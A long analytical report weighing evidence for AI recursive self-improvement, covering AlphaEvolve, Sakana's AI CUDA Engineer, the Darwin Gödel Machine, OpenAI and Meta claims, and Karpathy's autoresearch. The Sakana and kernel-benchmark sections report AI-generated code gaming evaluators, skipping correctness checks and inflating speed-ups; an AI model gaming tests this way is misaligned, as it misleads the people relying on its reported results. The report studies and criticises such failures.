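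The update also credits AlphaEvolve with ideas that cut the storage space software takes up by nearly 9%. This figure probably comes from *Magellan* (Chen, Novikov and colleagues, 2026), which used AlphaEvolve to improve a compiler's rule for function inlining. Inlining replaces a call to a function with a copy of the function's code, which can make a program larger or smaller depending on what the compiler can then simplify. Across more than ten of Google's production programs, the new rule produced files that were on average 8.79% smaller than those produced with the standard rule in LLVM, a widely used open-source compiler.

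But a neural network already in use for this job achieved 8.52%. AlphaEvolve's rule makes programs only about 0.3% smaller than that network does. The rule's main advantage is probably that its 143 lines of ordinary code are easier to maintain than a neural network inside a compiler.

The third number concerns Spanner, one of Google's main databases. Spanner periodically merges its stored files to keep them in order, so it may write a piece of data to disk several times after a user saves it once. AlphaEvolve's new rules for merging files cut the ratio of data written to data saved, called write amplification, by 20%. The update gives neither the original ratio nor the cost of those writes, so the overall saving is unknown.

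### No newer figure for Gemini's training

Google does not appear to have published a more recent figure for AlphaEvolve's effect on Gemini's overall training time. The May update contains none. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026), the July 2026 announcement that opened AlphaEvolve to all Google Cloud customers, repeats several of the May results but also gives no newer figure. Google Cloud cites the original 1% when it describes what AlphaEvolve has done for Gemini.

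Google may have found further savings and kept them secret, or it may have found little else worth announcing. Adding up the published results would not give a meaningful total, because they are percentages of different things: training time, fleet capacity, the speed of one kernel, and the size of a file.

Some customers report much larger effects on training. The payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to explore nearly 6,000 candidate programs over three weeks, and doubled the speed at which it trains one of its largest models. That halves the training time, a percentage saving about fifty times as large as Google's. The most likely reason is that Klarna's pipeline had far more waste to remove, since Google has had large teams working on the efficiency of Gemini's training for years. If so, savings of this size are weak evidence of what AlphaEvolve can still do for the leading AI developers.

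### The objection that the targets are narrow

AlphaEvolve's developers say its main limitation is that it needs an automated evaluator. The version Google now sells also needs one, which customers must write themselves.

In Google's successes, people had also isolated a component worth improving. Engineers had reduced job scheduling to a ranking based on four numbers, two for the job and two for the machine. AlphaEvolve did not discover that stranded memory was wasting capacity, or decide that a ranking function was the right place to fix it. Compiler developers had already separated the decision to inline a function from the code that checks whether inlining is legal, so a poor decision could never produce a broken program. This preparation is a large part of what makes AI research and engineering hard.

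The evaluator can be the hardest part of using AlphaEvolve. In *AI-PROPELLER*, Mamatha Ananda, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used it to improve the order in which a large program's code sits in memory. Ordinary variation in running time could hide the small gains, so the researchers switched off several processor features, fixed the clock speed and ran each candidate ten times. This reduced the variation to a few hundredths of a percent. The resulting rule made Clang, a large compiler, 1.6% faster. It didn't speed up Google Search until the researchers tuned it again for that program, and then the gain was 0.23%, which is still worth having at Google's scale.

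A flawed evaluator can also give high scores to invalid designs. One of ArchAgent's policies seemed to beat the previous record by 3% to 4%, but only by letting some data skip the cache, which the simulator does not support. The simulator had a check for this, but compiling it to run at full speed, which a search of this size required, removed the check. Gupta and colleagues still needed a lot of human work to confirm that engineers could build the surviving designs in hardware. Computer Architecture Today, discussing ArchAgent, adds that a large search produces only a mechanism and a score unless someone deliberately records how it reached them, and that without this record others have more difficulty assessing the result.

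So human effort limits how fast the savings can accumulate. If engineers need weeks to prepare each new target, the number of savings per year depends mostly on how long that preparation takes, however fast the search is. An engineering director at the development tools company JetBrains, who had used AlphaEvolve, said that engineers "still own the benchmark, review, and release decision".

### New ideas or tuned constants

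Some critics go further and argue that these systems mostly adjust numbers. A February 2026 reply on comp.compilers, a long-running newsgroup for compiler engineers, dismissed Magellan as a language model picking tuning parameters for a well-established optimization.

Inlining is well established, but in Magellan the language model writes the logic of the inlining rule, and a conventional tuning program called Vizier can then set the numbers. The criticism reverses these roles. Even without Vizier, the model's logic made Google's test program 5.2% smaller than LLVM's rule did. One of ArchAgent's policies also replaced the central mechanism of the design it started from.

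The criticism fits AI-PROPELLER much better. AlphaEvolve changed only the values of three constants and the way blocks of code are sorted there. For Google Search, Vizier kept the rule and chose new constants.

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most systematic evidence. The study recorded 121 runs of four publicly available systems that search roughly as AlphaEvolve does. The runs used five language models on 16 problems from mathematics and programming contests. A language model then sorted more than 10,000 edits into nine types, and its labels mostly agreed with those of people who checked a sample.

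Changes to numerical constants were the most common type of edit, but changes to a program's structure were more likely to raise the score. The search was also inefficient. In a typical run, about 30% of the lines the model added were exact copies of lines it had deleted earlier.

The researchers then tested how much of the progress a conventional tuner could have made. They took programs from the middle of mathematical runs, kept their structure fixed, and gave an ordinary tuning method 24 attempts to find better constants. In 13 of 15 cases, the tuned program matched or beat the best program from the full run. The language model seems to have found the useful structure fairly early and then spent much of the remaining time adjusting constants, often less well than the tuner did.

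This matters because recursive self-improvement depends on better models finding better optimizations. If an ordinary tuner can find an optimization, a better version of Gemini adds little and the feedback loop is weak at that point, even though the saving is worth as much as an equal one from a new idea.

The study is limited evidence about Google because it did not include AlphaEvolve, each run had only 100 rounds, and none of the problems involved kernels or data centers. Google's researchers had also already addressed part of the problem. Magellan can leave the constants to Vizier and use the language model for the logic, and with this setup the share of unusable candidates fell from over 65% to 13%.

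### Wider targets and better models

Defenders of the stronger claims can reply that the range of targets is growing. The May 2025 white paper covered four engineering problems at Google. By the summer of 2026, Google and its partners had applied AlphaEvolve to compilers, caches, a database, quantum circuits and other companies' training pipelines. In August, *ArchAgent v2* (2026) extended the hardware work to prefetching, in which a processor loads data before a program needs it.

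Novikov and colleagues had predicted something like this, expecting early successes to persuade people that good evaluators were worth building, which would lead to more discoveries. Once engineers have built an evaluator for a compiler, they can also reuse it with every new model. This is a good answer to the objection that AlphaEvolve works on only a few problems, but the system still depends on people, who chose each of these targets and decided how to score it.

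The other reply is that better base models improve the search itself. Unlike the earlier FunSearch, AlphaEvolve did better with larger models, at least on the white paper's matrix problem.

Chen and colleagues provide newer evidence from a practical problem, in which AlphaEvolve had to write an inlining rule that makes programs faster rather than smaller. Starting from a rule that never inlines anything, Gemini 2.5 Pro got stuck at a result 2.4% slower than LLVM's standard rule. Gemini 3 Pro, starting from the same rule, had only matched the standard rule after about a week. When the researchers then started Gemini 3 Pro from the best rule Gemini 2.5 Pro had written, it reached a result 0.61% faster than the standard.

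Google's published work comes closest to the feedback claim here, because a newer model started from an older model's result and improved it past the point where either had stalled alone. But this is only one experiment, and the researchers did not report giving Gemini 2.5 Pro a fresh run from its own best rule, so part of the gain may have come from the extra search. More importantly, nothing in the paper suggests that AlphaEvolve's earlier savings made Gemini 3 Pro the better model. AlphaEvolve would have benefited equally if Google had improved Gemini entirely by other means.

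## Sakana AI's faulty GPU speed-ups and its agent that edits its own code

On February 20, 2025, three months before AlphaEvolve's launch, the Tokyo company Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that writes kernels for Nvidia's GPUs. Sakana claimed that these kernels sped up common AI operations by 10 to 100 times, far more than any speed-up Google would report. Outside users tested the kernels and found that headline results came from code that exploited a flaw in Sakana's test. By February 24, the company had apologized.

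### How the system searched and scored

Most AI researchers build models in PyTorch, a software library that comes with fast kernels for common operations. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad et al., 2025) describes how the system searched for faster ones. A language model first rewrote a PyTorch operation in a simpler form and then translated it into CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its GPUs. If the new kernel failed to run or gave a wrong answer, the next prompt included a summary of the error. Once a kernel worked, several language models proposed 40 variations on it. Their prompts included up to five earlier kernels, sorted from slowest to fastest, and measurements of how kernels had used the GPU. The system also kept an archive of finished kernels to use as examples in later prompts. The whole process cost about $15 per kernel.

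An automated evaluator compared each kernel's output with PyTorch's and calculated the speed-up by dividing PyTorch's running time by the kernel's. The 250 tasks came from KernelBench, a public benchmark of single operations, short chains of operations and complete neural networks. Sakana's kernels matched or beat PyTorch on 186 tasks, with a median speed-up of 1.52 on those tasks.

Even taken at face value, these results showed speed-ups of roughly 10 to 100 times for only a few tasks, not for AI operations in general. Examples were 57 times for multiplying by a diagonal matrix and 112 times for a chain of three operations. For the 50 complete networks, the median speed-up was only 1.29. It fell to 0.92, meaning the new code was slower, when Sakana compared its kernels with the output of PyTorch's compiler.

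### The link to building better AI

Sakana presented the system as part of a larger plan to "automate the development of AI using AI", which it described in its press release as the way to much stronger AI. ARPU's *Sakana AI Claims 100x Boost in AI Training Efficiency* quotes this line under a headline that goes further than the research did. Sakana's system optimized only the forward pass, the calculation that turns a model's input into its output. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters. The system wrote no kernels for that, so even correct results would not have applied directly to training.

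Lange and colleagues did use the term "self-improvement" for one part of the system, the archive. Given similar kernels from it as examples, the language models translated six of 15 operations they had previously failed to translate. But three of the six kernels only matched PyTorch's speed, and the other three were roughly 30 to 100 times slower. Optimized kernels were also no better as examples than unoptimized translations. If each improvement had been helping to produce the next, the optimized kernels should have been more useful examples.

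### The correction

Halfacree (2025), in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, reports that outside analysts could not confirm the speed-ups. In a revised version of their report, Lange and colleagues credit a Twitter user, @main_horse, with helping to identify the problem. The program that tested the kernels had a flaw that some generated code exploited to avoid the correctness check.

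Sakana said in its apology that this had happened "in a number of cases" and that the system could exploit other weaknesses in the benchmark's tasks. The revised report gives the frequency as "a small percentage of cases". Even a small percentage can badly distort the results of a search that keeps the fastest kernels. Code that skips the work is usually the fastest, so the largest speed-ups are the most likely to be false.

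The company had some warning. According to Halfacree, it had already thrown out some early results because the system had gamed the benchmark. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had published its own kernel study days earlier, after removing KernelBench tasks it considered trivial or abnormal. Lange and colleagues knew of that study but kept every task to compare their results with the benchmark's original ones.

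Sakana's chief executive, David Ha, soon gave a much lower preliminary estimate, "closer to the 10% to 100% level", according to *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*, Techmeme's summary of a Nikkei Asia article. A kernel that is 10% to 100% faster saves 9% to 50% of an operation's time, compared with 90% to 99% for one that runs 10 to 100 times as fast.

In September, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) published a replacement paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*. They ran a revised system on 200 KernelBench tasks and measured an average speed-up of 3.13 over PyTorch. When they excluded the tasks with known flaws, the average fell to 1.49, which removed about three quarters of the apparent gain. These figures are for new kernels rather than the ones from February, so they do not directly correct the original claim.

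The researchers also built a stricter benchmark that varies the inputs and covers the backward pass. Their best forward kernels ran up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch on this benchmark, and the speed-ups for backward kernels were smaller. Some kernels for simple operations slowed down on input sizes that the search had not used, but one for part of an image-recognition network kept its speed-up.

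Sakana AI has replaced its original announcement with a page of the same name that does not mention speed-ups of 10 to 100 times. The summary of the revised February report still lists gains of at least 50 times.

Sakana does deserve credit for publishing its kernels, which is why outsiders needed only days to find the flaw.

### What a speed-up has to survive

Sakana's report shows how much a slow baseline can inflate a speed-up. Its kernel for layer normalization, an operation in most language models, ran 7.84 times as fast as ordinary PyTorch but only 0.69 times as fast as the code from PyTorch's compiler. That means the compiler, which any user can switch on, already made the operation about 11 times as fast.

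The 57-fold speed-up for diagonal matrices is probably also due in large part to its baseline. A diagonal matrix contains only zeros away from its diagonal, so multiplying another matrix by it only rescales that matrix's rows. A general multiplication routine also processes all the zeros, so almost any kernel that skips them will be far faster.

*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the choice of baseline affects the speed-ups measured for newer models. Nvidia's recent GPUs have special units that multiply matrices much faster at slightly lower precision. KernelBench's standard baseline leaves them off, although PyTorch users can turn them on with one line of code. On tasks that chain several operations, kernels written by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 ran on average 1.67 times as fast as the standard baseline, but only 0.88 times as fast as PyTorch with these units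 on.

Correctness tests also need to include inputs unlike those the kernel's author expects. KernelBench's usual inputs are all positive and of similar size. One GPT-5.5 kernel had a measured speed-up of 374 but was correct only for such inputs. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested every kernel on larger, smaller and negative inputs too. For single operations, these tests alone cut GPT-5.5's average speed-up from 1.37 to 1.17, and the more realistic baseline then reduced it to 0.90.

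They also removed three tasks whose correct answer is zero for every input, because a kernel could pass them without computing anything. One of the three is the task behind Sakana's 112-fold speed-up, so that result would have been meaningless even with a flawless test program.

Over all the tasks, GPT-5.5's average fell from 1.43 to 0.88, and none of the seven models in the study beat PyTorch on average. But GPT-5.5's kernels were faster than PyTorch on about half of the tasks, and an engineer would use only those. Each model also had only five attempts per task and no feedback from the test, while a system like AlphaEvolve can make thousands of attempts and build on the best.

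However, more searching also creates more opportunities to exploit the test. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) is a benchmark in which AI agents work on kernels over many attempts. Its checks rejected 589 submissions (14.5%) for gaming the evaluation.

The last requirement is an independent rerun. In *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026) ran each apparently faster kernel again in a separate process, with a stricter correctness test and new timings. They confirmed speed-ups by GPT-5.6 on 22 of 56 tasks, with a median of 1.235. Three other claimed speed-ups disappeared when they repeated the timing. Mistakes in the researchers' own test setup also hid three real speed-ups at first.

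These numbers make it possible to follow a local speed-up through to an overall saving. When Agarwal and colleagues trained a language model with 14 billion parameters, operations of the kind they thought AI-written kernels could improve took 16.1% of the time. Suppose that such kernels succeed on 22/56 of that work and run 1.235 times as fast there. The saving is then

**0.161 × 22/56 × (1 − 1/1.235) ≈ 1.2%**

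Agarwal and colleagues also put the realistic gain for language models at roughly 1%. Their table gives 2.4% for this training run, but that figure follows only from the higher success rate and speed-up they measured on recommendation systems.

The true figure could be higher than the estimate, which assumes that nobody can improve the matrix multiplication and attention kernels that take up most of a language model's running time, because experts have already optimized them. But AlphaEvolve's 1% came from improving such a kernel.

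### An agent that rewrites its own code

In May 2025, researchers from Sakana, the University of British Columbia and the Vector Institute presented a system that comes much closer to recursive self-improvement. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, which is based on Schmidhuber's Gödel machine but uses tests instead of proofs.

A run starts with one simple coding agent, a language model that can execute commands and edit files. In each of 80 rounds, the system picks an agent from its archive, favoring those with high scores and few descendants. The chosen agent examines records of its own attempts at programming tasks, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The system tests the resulting agent on ten tasks, and on more if it does well. Any agent that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores poorly, because its descendants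 may do better. The best agent's ancestors included two that scored worse than their own parents.

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source software projects, the best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes were practical, such as letting later agents view and edit part of a file instead of the whole, or make several attempts at a task and have a language model choose the best.

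Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the base model, did all the rewriting and stayed fixed, so the new code changed only how the agent used it. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes the underlying ideal as an AI that can rewrite "any code responsible for learning", but the system itself trained no model and could not change its rules for choosing parent agents and maintaining the archive.

Zhang and colleagues also deliberately chose a weak baseline, starting with a minimal agent so that any improvement would be easy to see. The final agent did about as well on SWE-bench as the best open-source agent whose results the benchmark's organizers had checked, but worse than the leading proprietary ones. Choosing the highest-scoring agent probably inflated the results too. The best Polyglot agent solved 38.0% of the 50 tasks used in the search but only 30.7% of the full benchmark, whereas the starting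 agent scored about 14% on both.

A comparison with a fixed improver matters more for recursive self-improvement than the headline scores do. When improved agents did the rewriting, the best SWE-bench result was 50.0%, against 39.0% when the original agent did all of it. A larger share of the new agents could also still edit code (51.3% against 32.5%). This is evidence for the feedback claim, and more encouraging than the inconclusive AIDE² experiment.

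The 11-point difference is not conclusive, though. Chance may explain part of it, since a single SWE-bench run took about two weeks and the researchers report repeated runs only for the full system on Polyglot. Improved agents may also have used more computing per rewrite, since making several attempts takes more computing than making one. The matched comparison that Wu, Wen and colleagues propose would be a cleaner test.

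Developers replace their base models often, so it also matters whether the improvements carry over to other models. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent from the SWE-bench run solved 59.5% of the tasks, compared with 19.0% for the original agent. But the Polyglot agent, which the system had tested with OpenAI's o3-mini during the search, raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score only from 35.6% to 36.8%. Some of an agent's gains from one round may therefore be worth little with a new model.

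### Do later rounds improve faster?

The Darwin Gödel Machine does not support the acceleration claim. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would keep producing gains, let alone faster ones.

Its successors reach higher scores, again with fixed base models, but they do not settle this either. In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) raised a small open model's Polyglot score from 50.8% to 93.3% by changing only the agent's code. The faster progress they report is relative to rival methods, not to the system's own earlier rounds.

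In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026) have the agent inspect the code and combine promising changes, instead of scoring every new version on programming tasks. Their agent went from 60.0% to 85.6% on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 86.7% on the same tasks but took almost nine times as long. The self-improvement process became much faster because people redesigned it.

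A score capped at 100% also makes acceleration hard to detect, because each round of improvement leaves less room for the next. Researchers would learn more by recording how much time and computing each further improvement takes on tasks that stay difficult.

The systems that Ren and colleagues compared also ended with similar scores, including 88.3% for a third method. We would expect this if the fixed base model limited performance, although 60 tasks are too few to be sure. If it does, an agent would have to improve the model itself to do much better. Zhang and colleagues would like a future version to rewrite its own training code, but they left this out of the first version because training a model takes so much computing.

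## What OpenAI and Meta said about early self-improvement

OpenAI and Meta continually train large language models, so their AI systems can work on model training itself, which the Darwin Gödel Machine did not change. In the summer of 2025, the heads of both companies wrote that some kind of self-improvement had begun, but neither gave a measurement. OpenAI has since published several measurements, but the savings it measured are in the cost of running its models, not training them.

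### Altman's "larval version"

In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that existing AI tools would help researchers find new insights and build better AI. He conceded that this was not the same as a system "completely autonomously updating its own code", but called it "a larval version of recursive self-improvement".

The difference is that people still do the improving. A researcher might get an idea or some code from an AI tool, but the researcher decides whether it is good and whether to use it in the next model. Fortune (2025) read the essay the same way. Altman was therefore making the contribution claim. He also raised acceleration as a possibility, saying that progress would obviously be much faster if AI allowed people to do a decade's research in a year or a month.

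He named no AI-discovered optimization. His only evidence was that scientists reported being "two or three times more productive" than before AI, and he did not say who they were, whether they worked on AI, or how they arrived at the number. Even if accurate, the figure would not measure how much faster research was moving. As a hypothetical example, if half of a project's time is spent waiting for experiments to run, tripling the speed of everything else shortens the project by a third (0.5 × (1 − 1/3)), so researchers finish projects 1.5 times as fast.

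Salaries would not settle the matter either. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz listed reasons why a jump in productivity might raise pay by only about 10%, and only years later.

Altman had earlier called self-improving AI "really scary" and said OpenAI wasn't pursuing it, according to a footnote in Nate Silver's 2024 book *On the Edge*, quoted in a forum post titled *Sam Altman apparently claims OpenAI doesn't plan to do recursive self improvement*. The change may partly be a matter of definition. Silver was describing people training an AI to make a better AI, whereas Altman's larval version covers any researcher with a helpful tool. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), an OpenAI policy paper, uses RSI in a similarly broad sense. It reports "early signs" of RSI and explains the term as AI development "itself accelerated by AI", a definition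 that a good coding assistant would meet.

### Zuckerberg's "glimpses"

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, used stronger words. In *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter dated July 30, 2025, he wrote that Meta had begun to see "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves", and that the improvement was "slow for now, but undeniable". Read literally, this describes AI systems improving without the researcher who improves them in Altman's version. But Zuckerberg named no system and gave no example.

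Futurism complained at the time that the letter had no details about the glimpses. But the magazine itself used the term "recursive self-improvement" loosely, citing Voyager, a 2023 program that plays Minecraft, as a system that had already achieved it. Voyager used GPT-4 to write and rewrite its own code, but GPT-4 itself did not improve.

Zuckerberg did give an example later that day, during Meta's *Second Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025). When an analyst asked what he had learned about AI in recent months, he said teams had adapted Llama 4, Meta's language model, to build autonomous agents that "can help improve the Facebook algorithm" and so increase quality and engagement. He called this "fairly profound" but said it was happening "in low volume" and that he wasn't sure it had contributed much to the quarter's earnings.

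The Facebook algorithm decides which posts people see. A better one may keep them on the site longer, but it doesn't directly help anyone build a better Llama. In this example, one AI system improves another, which falls short of even the contribution claim unless Meta also used such agents on its language models. A better Facebook algorithm could help indirectly, since advertising revenue pays for data centers. Altman describes a loop of that kind in his essay, but it would work just as well if human engineers had improved the algorithm.

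Meta could have measured the agents' effect. On the same call, it reported that a better ad-ranking model had increased the rate at which ads led to purchases or other desired actions by about 5% on Instagram and 3% on Facebook. Zuckerberg also mentioned Meta's well-developed systems for testing changes to its apps, which Meta could have used to count how many of the agents' changes passed and to measure how much they raised engagement compared with changes written by people. Meta probably gave no figure because the effect was still small, as "low volume" suggests.

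When an analyst asked about research plans, Zuckerberg called self-improvement "a very important area" and declined to go into detail. He argued that an AI system meant to be smarter than people can't learn only from people, so it has to find a way to improve itself. This explains why Meta would want self-improvement, but it isn't evidence that Meta has achieved any. When another analyst asked how outsiders could judge the company's progress, his answer included how much Meta's leading models improve its other AI systems, but he gave no figure.

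### The tasks behind "instrumental in creating itself"

OpenAI was far more specific in February 2026. In *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), it called its new coding model the first that was "instrumental in creating itself". The tasks it described fall into four groups, and only one task is plainly an optimization:

| Type of work | What OpenAI described |
|---|---|
| Optimization | Optimizing and adapting the harness, the software that connects the model to its tools |
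| Debugging | Debugging the training run; finding errors in how the harness presented information to the model; finding out why the system so rarely reused earlier calculations |
| Operations | Monitoring the training run; managing deployment; adding or removing GPUs as user traffic changed; keeping response times stable |
| Analysis | Tracking patterns during training; comparing the model's behavior with that of earlier models; interpreting test results; building data pipelines and charts |

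The word "itself" is more accurate here than it was for AlphaEvolve, because early versions of GPT‑5.3‑Codex helped train and release later versions of the same model. But some of the work, such as managing GPUs during the launch, came too late to help create the model. OpenAI also often credits "Codex", the name of its coding product, without specifying which model did the work.

The announcement supports the contribution claim. OpenAI also wrote that the model had accelerated its own development, which comes close to the feedback claim. But it did not report how much sooner the model was ready or whether later versions made further improvements more easily. The only speed-up in the announcement was that the model runs 25% faster for users. This came from improvements to infrastructure and to the software that runs the model, and OpenAI did not say that the model had found those improvements.

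Outsiders can rerun some of the public benchmarks. GPT‑5.3‑Codex scored 77.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work, compared with 64.0% for its predecessor. But outsiders can't tell from the scores whether the improvement came from early versions of the model or from OpenAI's engineers.

Ars Technica's *With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI pitches Codex for more than just writing code* (2026) called headlines about a model that "built itself" an overstatement and noted that other software companies already used AI for similar tasks. Futurism's *Creation Myth* also said this was "not quite" recursive self-improvement.

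Both are right about the headlines, but ordinary work can matter a great deal when the product is an AI model. Suppose a 50-day training run loses two days to faults, and an agent halves that loss by finding their causes faster. The run would be 2% shorter, twice the saving that Google reported from AlphaEvolve's kernel work. The figures for this run are invented, but OpenAI must know the real ones, and it could have backed up its anecdote by publishing the time lost to faults before and after it used Codex.

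### Measured savings in running the models

OpenAI began to publish such figures in April, for a different part of its work. Its software used to split requests into a fixed number of pieces so that many users could share a chip, but this suited some traffic patterns better than others. According to *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), Codex analyzed weeks of traffic and wrote new rules for dividing the work, which made the model generate text more than 20% faster. The fixed split was a weaker baseline than the expert-written heuristic that AlphaEvolve had to beat.

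*How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency*, published in July 2026, gives the most detailed account. GPT‑5.6 Sol, the largest model in its family, rewrote the kernels that OpenAI uses to serve customers. Together with its other kernel improvements, this cut "end-to-end" serving costs by 20%, which means the overall cost of serving fell by that much, not just the cost of one part. If serving customers took half of OpenAI's computing power (an invented share), the saving would free about 10% of the company's total.

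Sol also worked on speculative decoding, in which a small "draft" model quickly guesses the next few tokens (words or parts of words) and the large model checks them all at once instead of generating each one separately. The more guesses the large model accepts, the less work it has to do. Sol ran hundreds of experiments on the draft model's design, which went well beyond tuning constants because Sol was changing the structure of a neural network. It then launched and monitored the model's training, stepping in when hardware failed or the training became unstable. Token generation became more than 15% more efficient.

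OpenAI says a third change, better distribution of work across its machines, "dramatically reduced" costs, but it gives no figure. It also doesn't describe the kernels Sol started from, so it is hard to know how much of the 20% came from easy fixes. People at OpenAI had also prepared for this work by training GPT‑5.6 specifically to write kernels and investing heavily in tools to check them, including an open-source program called FpSan. Sakana's first system lacked this kind of checking. Anyone can inspect FpSan, but not the kernels or the cost accounts. Customers can see OpenAI's prices and time its responses, but they can't tell from either whether a person or a model found a saving.

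Cheaper serving could contribute to further improvements sooner than Google's 1% cut in training time, although it does not directly shorten a training run. OpenAI's researchers use the same kind of model as a coding agent. If those agents also become 20% cheaper to run, the same budget buys 1.25 times as much of their work, with no wait for a new model. Some of that work could go into finding the next saving. OpenAI has described the other steps in this process, but it has not reported that the savings made later ones easier to find.

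When OpenAI writes that its improvements "compound", it means that savings in separate parts of a system multiply. If one change leaves 80% of the cost and another leaves 90% of the rest, 72% remains. This would be true even if people had found both changes. For RSI, the first saving would have to help produce the second. OpenAI presents this only as a hope, writing that the model's role makes the company "optimistic" that the pace of optimizations will accelerate.

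GPT‑5.6 Sol also helped to train Luna, a smaller model in the same family rather than its successor. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that Sol needed only a brief prompt to choose training settings, select GPUs and run a script for Luna's post-training, the later stage that shapes how a finished model behaves. Sol scored 16.2 points higher than GPT‑5.5 on OpenAI's internal benchmark for recursive self-improvement, which outsiders cannot run. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that none of the three GPT‑5.6 models reached the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

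### Three days of agent work for every human day

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports that by mid-August the company's research organization as a whole was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, agents had worked fewer total hours than people. Experiments per researcher were also at their highest since tracking began in January 2025.

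The 3.1 figure measures how long agents ran, not what they produced. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described it as "three days of research output", but OpenAI had written "effort". The investor Tomasz Tunguz compared it to paying for a second and third shift, which is not the same as tripling productivity. If an hour of agent work were worth a tenth of a researcher's hour (a hypothetical rate), 3.1 agent days would add 31% to the organization's output. The rate could be much higher for routine coding and close to zero for choosing research directions.

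OpenAI acknowledges most of the limits of these measures. It expects overall progress to lag behind them, because the tasks that agents handle worst will take up more of researchers' time and because computing power will remain scarce. The increase in experiments is partly due to its larger supply of chips. High-level planning remained a tiny part of what agents did, and people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

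OpenAI also announced that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live (2026) objected that the company had set the goal, defined it, taken the measurements and graded itself. The objection is fair, though it concerns the assessment's independence more than its accuracy. OpenAI explained some of its methods and their limits, which neither Altman nor Zuckerberg had done in 2025.

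The same post includes indirect evidence that spare computing power at OpenAI gets used for research. In August, security restrictions cut the GPUs assigned to GPT‑6 Astra, its newest model, by 59.2% in one week. Researchers quickly switched to other models. In the training workloads OpenAI analyzed, this made up for about 85% of the drop. If faster kernels free up computing power for research teams, the teams will probably use that too.

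Willison suggested that RSI had become OpenAI's "new AGI". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the company's older goal, and its meaning is just as flexible. At Astra's launch three days earlier, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI also said that other models had played a significant role in supervising Astra's training, a first for the company. This is another potentially important claim about AI's contribution, but OpenAI gave no measure of how much those models helped.

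### How far to trust the insiders

The best reason to take the executives seriously is that they see results nobody else does. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), cites unpublished "internal results" as the basis for his "strong expectation" that current progress could continue into recursive self-improvement. Such results can be real. Google, for example, used AlphaEvolve for a year before announcing it.

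The companies also have a commercial reason to make self-improvement sound close. Zuckerberg spoke of glimpses of self-improvement on a call in which Meta told investors to expect up to $72 billion of capital spending that year, and OpenAI reused its 3.1 figure in a post about how customers grow their spending on its products. But some of their statements were unhelpful to sales. Zuckerberg played down the effect of Meta's agents. Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and he hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common.

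Kahn finds Pachocki's position circular because Pachocki's main argument for training smarter models quickly is the need to defend against other powerful AI. His criticism is of OpenAI's strategy and gives no reason to doubt that the internal results exist.

Companies have good reason to keep a kernel or a training method secret, but less reason to withhold the percentage improvement it produced. OpenAI disclosed a 20% cut in serving costs without publishing the code behind it. Meta could have given a similar figure for its ranking agents, and OpenAI could give one for the training time that its models save.

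## Karpathy's autoresearch experiment on training a small model

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI and former head of AI at Tesla, released autoresearch, a project that gives an AI agent the code for training a small language model and lets the agent try out changes for hours or days without help. The experiment is much smaller than Google's or OpenAI's, but anyone with a suitable GPU can repeat it.

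### One file and five minutes

The autoresearch README describes the deliberately simple design as "One GPU, one file, one metric". The file contains about 630 lines of code taken from nanochat, Karpathy's larger project for training a language model cheaply. As Garry's List explains, a person writes the agent's instructions in a text file. The agent edits the training code, trains a model for exactly five minutes, and measures its validation loss, which is lower when the model better predicts text it was not trained on. The agent keeps the change if the loss has fallen; otherwise, it restores the old code and tries something else.

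Because the training time is fixed, a change can succeed by making each training step faster or more useful. A commenter on Hacker News pointed out that a change could help in the first five minutes but hold the model back in a longer run.

The agent must also follow an instruction to loop forever. According to AI Productivity, Karpathy found that GPT-5.4 failed to do this, while Claude Opus 4.6 worked for more than 12 hours.

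### From 2.02 hours to 1.80

Karpathy ran the agent for about two days on a 12-layer version of nanochat. gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026) reports that the agent tried roughly 700 changes and found about 20 that lowered the loss. The gains added up when he combined the changes, and carried over to a 24-layer model.

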